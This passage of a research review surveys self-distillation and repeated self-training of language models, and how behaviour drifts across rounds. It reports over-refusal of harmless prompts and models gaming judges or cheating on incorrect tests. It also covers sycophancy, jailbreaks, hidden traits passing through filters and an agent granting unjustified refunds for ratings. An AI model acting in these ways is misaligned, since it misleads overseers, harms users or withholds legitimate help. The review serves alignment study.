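On-policy self-distillation clearly increased how often the model rejected nonsense, and brought its score level with Gemini 3 Pro's. On the sensible rewrites, every method except SFT with Sonnet's feedback left the model about as helpful as before, with no false refusals, so the improvement didn't come from objecting to prompts in general. But none of the rewrites concerned safety, so the test doesn't show whether the model began to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

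SFT on self-refined responses failed, but the experiment didn't test repeated fine-tuning on fresh responses. Qwen refined its responses for three rounds, then the researchers fine-tuned it on the finished batch. The fine-tuned model never wrote new responses for another round of training. In on-policy self-distillation, by contrast, the model wrote four new responses to each prompt as training went on.

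Kirkby and O'Neill conclude that a model needs both its own responses and feedback on every token. Their results don't quite establish this, because SFT on self-refined responses also used text written by Qwen and gave a target for every token, yet it failed. Qwen wrote those revisions with criticism in its prompt, which may have made them unlike its unaided responses. SFT also can't mark down individual tokens, whereas the copy can. The comparison changed both of these things along with the timing.

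The two forms of self-distillation give a cleaner comparison because they used the same constitution, copy and scoring rule, but differed in whether the student or the copy wrote the responses. Kirkby and O'Neill explain the result by analogy with imitation learning, where a learner that sees only an expert's behaviour gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. If the student accepts a false premise in the first sentence of its response, the copy can still favour words that correct it in the second. The copy's own responses may never contain that mistake, in which case they can't teach the student to recover from it.

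A small calculation supports this explanation. In the earlier example, the copy with the rules gave "can't" a probability of 0.6 and "think" 0.3, while the plain model gave them 0.2 and 0.7. With a simple policy-gradient step of size 1, the logit for "can't" rises by an average of 0.58 if the copy generates the token and 0.29 if the student does. The copy's responses therefore raise the logit more at this one position. If training on them is less effective overall, the cause is probably which later positions the student is trained on, or details of the training.

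However, transfer doesn't always require fresh responses. Training on a single batch of Anthropic's advice data produced it, though in a far more capable model and with carefully reasoned responses.

The Baseten result needs repeating before it can support a general claim. It comes from one small model and 50 nonsense questions. If a model rejects half of the questions, the standard error of its rejection rate is about 7 percentage points. A panel of three models judged the answers. Baseten also sells services for training and running models. Kirkby and O'Neill say they can't tell whether the model learned a principle about false premises.

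### Distilling instructions with fresh responses

In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same method with shorter instructions. One system prompt helped the model answer multiple-choice medical questions, and another helped it classify hateful or otherwise unsafe text. The teacher was a frozen model that saw the prompt, and training reduced KL(student ‖ teacher) at each token. They also ran ordinary context distillation on the teacher's responses for comparison. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 500 held-out questions per task.

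| Model and task | No prompt | With the prompt | Ordinary context distillation | On-policy context distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medical | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, safety | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
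| Qwen2.5 7B, safety | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

Both forms of training beat leaving the instructions in the prompt. Training on the student's own responses usually helped further, but most of the differences are small compared with the standard error of about two points per score. The held-out questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, so these scores measure how well the models learned the trained task.

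Ye and colleagues also describe better "out-of-distribution" performance, but their tests mostly measure forgetting. For example, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on the safety task and tested it on medical questions. With on-policy training, it kept its original medical accuracy, about 4 points above the model trained on the teacher's responses. This result doesn't show that the model applied the safety instructions to a new kind of case. The safety scores don't measure over-refusal either, because the task was to classify text rather than to answer or refuse requests.

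Their comparison of teachers bears more directly on how to design a training loop. Qwen2.5-3B reached 56.8% medical accuracy with a frozen teacher, but 50.0% with a teacher that changed along with the student. On Sokoban, another model solved 53.9% with the frozen teacher and 18.8% with the changing one, which also sometimes made training unstable. Baseten also used a frozen teacher. A model can therefore benefit from fresh responses without an updated teacher, and may do worse if the teacher changes as the model learns.

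Other methods for training a model on a constitution combine several kinds of training. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes teaching three open models hand-written constitutions for 11 personas, first through DPO and then through SFT on synthetic introspective text. Comparing only the original and finished models would not separate the effects of the two stages.

### Ignoring misleading cues

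Some rules concern what a model should ignore. A model may answer a question correctly but change its answer when the user suggests a wrong one, a fault known as sycophancy. It may also refuse a harmful request but comply when a user makes the same request through role-play or another trick, known as a jailbreak.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) had models answer a plain prompt, then fine-tuned them to give the same response when a misleading cue was added. This resembles context distillation, except that the responses come from a prompt without the misleading cue rather than one with helpful instructions. The method can only extend good behaviour the model already shows on plain prompts. For the jailbreak training, the researchers therefore kept only requests that the model refused when they were stated plainly but answered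 when they were disguised.

The paper calls these responses "fresh" because the model being trained wrote them, and calls responses from older models "stale". But each model wrote its responses once, before a single pass of training, so the experiment compares a frozen batch of the model's own responses with a frozen batch of outside ones. It does not test the effect of renewing responses each round.

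To study sycophancy, the researchers trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash on several sets of multiple-choice questions, then tested them on MMLU questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Training on a model's own responses reduced sycophancy without lowering accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions. Training on responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo gave worse results on both measures, apart from one tie. But GPT-3.5 Turbo was much weaker than some of the models being trained, so the quality of its responses could explain the difference as easily as the fact that another model wrote them.

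The test questions were new, but they used the same kind of cue as in training. Because the user's suggestion was always wrong in the test, a model could also do well by learning to avoid whichever answer the user preferred. Plain MMLU questions wouldn't reveal this, since they contain no suggestion. A fuller test would include users who suggest the right answer, much as Baseten's test included questions that made sense.

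The jailbreak experiment measured over-refusal. The training set contained about 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model, and the tests mixed kinds of jailbreak used in training with new kinds. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack success rate on one test fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. Because so few attacks succeeded, the model must have resisted most of the new kinds too, unless the test contained very few of them.

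The safer model also answered fewer harmless prompts that look harmful, averaging 75.5% across two tests. Irpan and colleagues also tried training the model to match its internal activations, rather than its words, to those for the plain prompt. That version answered 88.3% of the harmless prompts, but 38.1% of attacks succeeded on average, compared with 5.7% for the version trained on responses. The two tests had only 191 harmless prompts in total and deliberately used unusual requests, so these rates don't predict how often the model would refuse ordinary users.

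Training on a model's own responses had no consistent advantage over training on an older model's. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash led to significantly less over-refusal on one of the two tests, but responses from older models consistently lowered MMLU scores. The older models' responses may have done less damage than GPT-3.5 Turbo's because the older models were closer in ability to the models being trained.

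Part of the over-refusal came from how the researchers chose among training settings, since some settings gave smaller safety gains with less loss of helpfulness. They also left out the usual remedy of adding examples of harmless prompts with proper answers. They expect such examples would reduce over-refusal but did not test this.

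## Whether behaviour drifts over repeated rounds

A model that refuses too many harmless requests at the end of training may have picked up the habit all at once or gradually over the rounds. Gradual drift can start when a small sample of responses happens to misrepresent the model's habits, when a judge favours something the rule doesn't ask for, or when responses that look acceptable carry a trait the judge doesn't detect.

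### Chance in a small sample

Suppose half of a model's responses are warm and half are plain, and the judge favours neither. In each round, developers sample 30 responses, and the next model copies the proportions in that sample exactly. The first sample will typically miss an even split by about 9 percentage points. The next model starts from this new split, and no step in the process corrects it towards the original.

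Variety can be measured as the probability that two random responses differ in style. Two responses from the new model trace back to the same one of the N sampled responses with probability 1/N, in which case they share a style. Each round therefore multiplies the expected variety by 1 − 1/N, and after t rounds the expected share of the original variety left is (1 − 1/N)ᵗ.

| Responses per round | Expected variety left after ten rounds | Typical distance from an even split |
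|---|---|---|
| 30 | 71% | 27 points |
| 100 | 90% | 15 points |
| 1,000 | 99% | 5 points |

When drift is due to chance, some runs become warmer and others plainer, but the average over many runs stays at 50%. A judge's preference instead moves the runs in the same direction, so developers can test for chance drift by repeating the loop with new random seeds.

This is an idealisation, because fine-tuning doesn't copy frequencies exactly and a model learns a style from all its prompts together. But it suggests that chance causes little drift in common habits when each round uses thousands of responses. Rare responses can still disappear, as they do in model collapse.

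### Seeded traits over repeated rounds

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether training models on their predecessors' text is idempotent, meaning that repeating it changes nothing further. They used a small set of examples to give a model one of seven traits: mystical bliss, superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, a tendency to give harmful advice, or pessimism about shares in the chipmaker NVIDIA. This seed model answered everyday questions about work, health and life. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the answers, had that copy answer more questions, and repeated the process.

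GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100 on 12 test questions. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the seed model's.

Most traits faded or stayed level. With enough examples, bliss lasted for 20 rounds in Qwen3-4B without growing. Traits grew mainly with very small datasets, and whether they did depended on tiny details such as the number of seed examples. Superstitious optimism grew when the seed set had 24 examples and each later round had 30 or 40, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth round. Sampling noise would produce a similar pattern, since it can strengthen or weaken a trait in a small dataset but has little effect in a large one.

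The researchers reran cases that had amplified, using new random seeds. When they kept the same seed model, 43 of 170 reruns amplified again, and 36 of those involved hopelessness. When they also retrained the seed model, only one of 170 amplified again. This last figure makes amplification look more fragile than it is, because the retrained seed models often failed to acquire the trait and so had nothing to amplify.

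In a separate experiment, models continued neutral opening lines into whole documents instead of answering questions. Traits grew stronger in 12 of 270 trials, or about 4%. In Qwen3-32B, bliss and harmful advice grew when each round used 30 documents, but faded or stayed level with 50 or more.

Amplification usually made the models less coherent. The optimistic model ended up writing little except lucky emojis, and the hopeless ones repeated apologies. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural deterrent, since an incoherent model can't act on its trait very effectively. Their sycophancy runs weaken the argument, because those models stayed fluent on the surface while praising users who planned to stop their medication or replace surgery with essential oils.

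Results differed under preference training, where each round used DPO to train the model to prefer the latest model's responses to the original model's. When training continued from the previous round's model, optimism and bliss grew reliably across many settings, misanthropy grew moderately and harmful advice barely grew. Coherence scores mostly stayed high, although sentences became much shorter. When each round restarted from the original model, traits rarely grew, and in the one exception growth stopped after the second round.

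Continuing from the last model doesn't cause amplification by itself. Roe and colleagues found no significant growth when they trained one model continuously on its own documents, and hopelessness behaved much the same under SFT whether they continued or restarted. The DPO runs combined continued training with a preference that pushed the model away from its starting point every round.

The judge in an alignment loop may favour the same things every round, which could create a similar push. The SFT experiments had no judge, so they didn't test this. Most of them also restarted from the original model each round, so each new model had to relearn the trait from its predecessor's text. A habit the original model already had wouldn't need relearning and might not fade. Apart from coherence, the researchers scored only the planted trait, so they could have missed others that developed.

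### Judges with blind spots

The effect of a judge's fixed preference compounds over rounds, and the problem can't be seen in the judge's own scores. Recent experiments with RL, where a model also trains on its own responses, show that scores and behaviour can diverge widely. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a model answered questions about charts but was rewarded only for format. The reward rose 4.7-fold, while accuracy rose only 1.1-fold.

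*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a subtler failure in a model that had to explain a decision by citing the features behind it. One judge checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, and the model learned to pad its list, in one case citing eight features when three were enough. Its explanations didn't become unusually long, so a check on length would have missed the change. When the researchers used an exact reward instead, the score on held-out cases rose from 0.73 to 0.87, so the judge caused the problem, not training on the model's own responses. A judge that checks only whether a refusal to diagnose contains a sufficient reason could also teach a model to list every reason it can find.

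More detailed training records wouldn't solve this. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that if all information about correctness comes from one judge, the training record can't be used to identify that judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge accepts both a proper refusal and a disguised diagnosis. Both are logged as passes, and adding the model's probabilities or gradients to the log doesn't show which response broke the rule.

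An accurate judge can also be too narrow. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise as AI agents improve themselves. One tested method, Absolute-Zero, has a model invent coding problems and solve them, while a program checks the answers by running the code. Every model tested became less safe after this training. In runs of 200 steps, the share of safe responses to harmful requests declined gradually. SEAgent, which learns to use a computer by practising tasks it has failed, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

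The models' self-generated data contained no openly unsafe material, so filtering for it would have removed little. Additional safety training raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below its original level.

These before-and-after comparisons don't show that self-training caused the decline. In the mathematics experiments by Ren, Wang and colleagues, safety also declined after SFT on another model's solutions. Learning to solve problems may weaken refusals whatever the source of the training data. Some of the Absolute-Zero models also started as base models, so their safe behaviour may already have been fragile.

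### Drift from safe responses

Drift can also begin with responses that almost any judge would accept. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) trained Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B on 20 harmful requests that both models initially refused or answered safely. A copy of the model was given an irrelevant or mildly positive cue, such as "I like Owls" or "Excellent". The model being trained, called the student, learned to match the copy's token probabilities without the cue. The updated student then served as the copy for the next step.

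The table shows how many harmful requests the models complied with on SORRY-Bench, a separate safety test, after training with "Excellent".

| Training | Qwen3 14B | Phi-4 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 26% |
| Harmful prompts, responses written with the cue | 97% | 94% |
| Selected harmless prompts, responses written with the cue | 83% | 70% |
| Selected harmless prompts, responses written without the cue | 53% | 70% |

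The current model wrote all the responses, with or without the cue. When it answered the harmful prompts without the cue, compliance rose less, to between 47% and 57%. A simulated user who praised the model's refusals also caused drift, raising Qwen's compliance to as much as 64%. Performance on mathematics and instruction-following stayed intact, so tests of older abilities wouldn't have revealed the problem.

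The cause is unclear. Before training, the cues either lowered compliance or left it unchanged, so repeating their initial effect can't explain the rise. The cue "Do not help with my request" didn't lead to misalignment, and neither did training on random harmless prompts. The researchers chose the harmless prompts in the table by estimating which ones would most increase the model's preference for responses from an already misaligned version.

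The researchers reported the epoch with the highest misalignment, so the table shows peak drift rather than typical drift. The responses may also have been less harmful than the compliance rates suggest. On StrongREJECT, which scores harmfulness, Phi-4's score rose only from 4% to 18% after training on harmless prompts without the cue, and Qwen's didn't rise significantly.

No judge filtered out unsafe responses as they began to appear. Filtering might have limited the later drift, although there would have been nothing to reject at the start. Freezing the copy is another possible safeguard, since Ye and colleagues found that updating it along with the student sometimes made training unstable.

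### Traits that pass through a filter

In context distillation, instructions that developers remove before training can still influence the model, even if a judge rejects every response that visibly follows them. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) describes a small experiment with GPT-4o-mini on coding problems that each included one incorrect test. A system prompt encouraged the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special code for the incorrect one, and the model cheated this way 28% of the time.

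The researchers took solutions GPT-4o-mini had written and kept only the honest ones, using a model judge and manual checks, which left 146 examples. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these without the system prompt, it cheated more on new problems of the same kind, but it cheated less when they trained it on its honest solutions with the system prompt left in.

The reasoning in the accepted responses probably caused much of the effect. Half of them mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. Readers proposed training on the code alone to see whether the effect disappeared, and one researcher agreed this would be informative. The same training examples increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already cheated often. The experiment covers only one kind of task, and the researchers don't think this mechanism explains cheating by leading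 models today.

The same process had a better effect in Kutasov and colleagues' honeypot experiments, where the removed instructions had asked for careful ethical reasoning. Both results suggest that a judge should read the reasoning as well as the final action.

A trait can also pass through text that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. In a typical version, one copy of a model is told to love cats and writes sequences of numbers, and a filter removes any response that contains anything else. Another copy of the same model, fine-tuned on the remaining responses without the instruction, then names cats more often as its favourite animal, even though the training data contains no visible reference to cats.

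The effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depends on the rank of the LoRA update, which controls how many independent directions the added weights can use. In Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but was only 10.3% at rank 512. With full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared. It also depended on context, since the rate at rank 32 was only 12.9% without the system prompt used in training.

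Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a hidden trait over ten generations. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, had each write number sequences, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the sequences that passed a filter. They repeated this step ten times. The share of responses mentioning owls fell from 100% to 55.6% after one generation and 21.1% after ten, compared with none for the original model. After the first generation, the rate fell by an average of about 10% per step. The trait therefore passed through the filter repeatedly, but faded instead of growing. They chose two of the three starting models because most of their output passed the filter, so other models might lose the trait at a different rate.

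When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activations were still shifted in the direction associated with the owl preference. A test under one system prompt can therefore miss a trait that appears under another.

Researchers disagree about whether two models must share their initial weights for a trait to transfer between them. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must, while *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models with different initial weights, training data, sizes and architectures. The dispute matters most when a model is trained on an outside model's responses, because a self-training loop always uses closely related models. The second paper also reports that removing words related to the trait greatly reduced transfer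 between copies of the same model but didn't eliminate it.

The training signal also affects what a student learns. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student learned a numerical task from filtered, unrelated text when trained to match the teacher's token probabilities, but learned only the answer format when trained on the sampled text alone. Self-distillation that matches token probabilities may therefore transmit more hidden information than SFT on the same responses. A trait may also change as it passes from teacher to student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher's favourite colour can make a student favour a related colour more strongly than the original one.

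### Measurements during a loop

Because drift can come from the judge used in training, developers need a second judge to score a held-out test of the rule after each round. The second judge should be independent of the first, such as a person or an unrelated model, and its scores shouldn't influence training. Developers could run the test with and without the training system prompt, and have the second judge read the model's reasoning. If the pass rate rises under the first judge but stays level or falls under the second, the model is probably learning the first judge's mistakes.

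The test also needs many harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones. If over-refusal rises from 5% to 10%, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points with 50 prompts and 1.7 points with 500. Comparing each round with the original model makes gradual changes easier to detect. In the earlier biased-judge example, a test with 100 responses can reliably detect the shift towards the warm style after five rounds, but not after one.

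KL divergence from the original model can show when behaviour needs a closer look, but not whether the change is good. In the earlier example, the judge's desirable change to the probabilities of "can't", "think" and "suspect" gives a KL(new ‖ old) of 0.38 nats. If a model goes from complying with one harmful request in 1,000 to one in ten, the same measure, applied to its choice between complying and refusing, gives 0.37 nats.

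Coherence needs more than one measure. Roe and colleagues combined a judge's score with sentence length, the share of emojis and perplexity. Ordinary perplexity can make repetitive text look normal, because each repetition is easy to predict from the last. They therefore also calculated perplexity on short blocks of text, without the earlier context.

They measured variety by the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible choices the model has at each token. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. For the three words above, the average value is 2.2 before training and 2.3 afterwards. A model that always chose the same word would have a value of 1. In the DPO runs, the branching factor initially rose as traits grew, so stable or rising variety doesn't rule out drift. It later fell sharply in the runs that lost coherence.

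Developers need these results before each new model starts writing training data. Gradual drift may leave time to react, but behaviour can also change suddenly. In one of Shao and colleagues' experiments, a customer-service agent learned from stored experiences instead of retraining. It stayed safe for about 50 rounds, then gave an unjustified refund, received a high rating, and began treating refunds as a way to earn good ratings. Shao and colleagues recommend saving versions that have passed safety tests, so developers can return to one if a later version fails.
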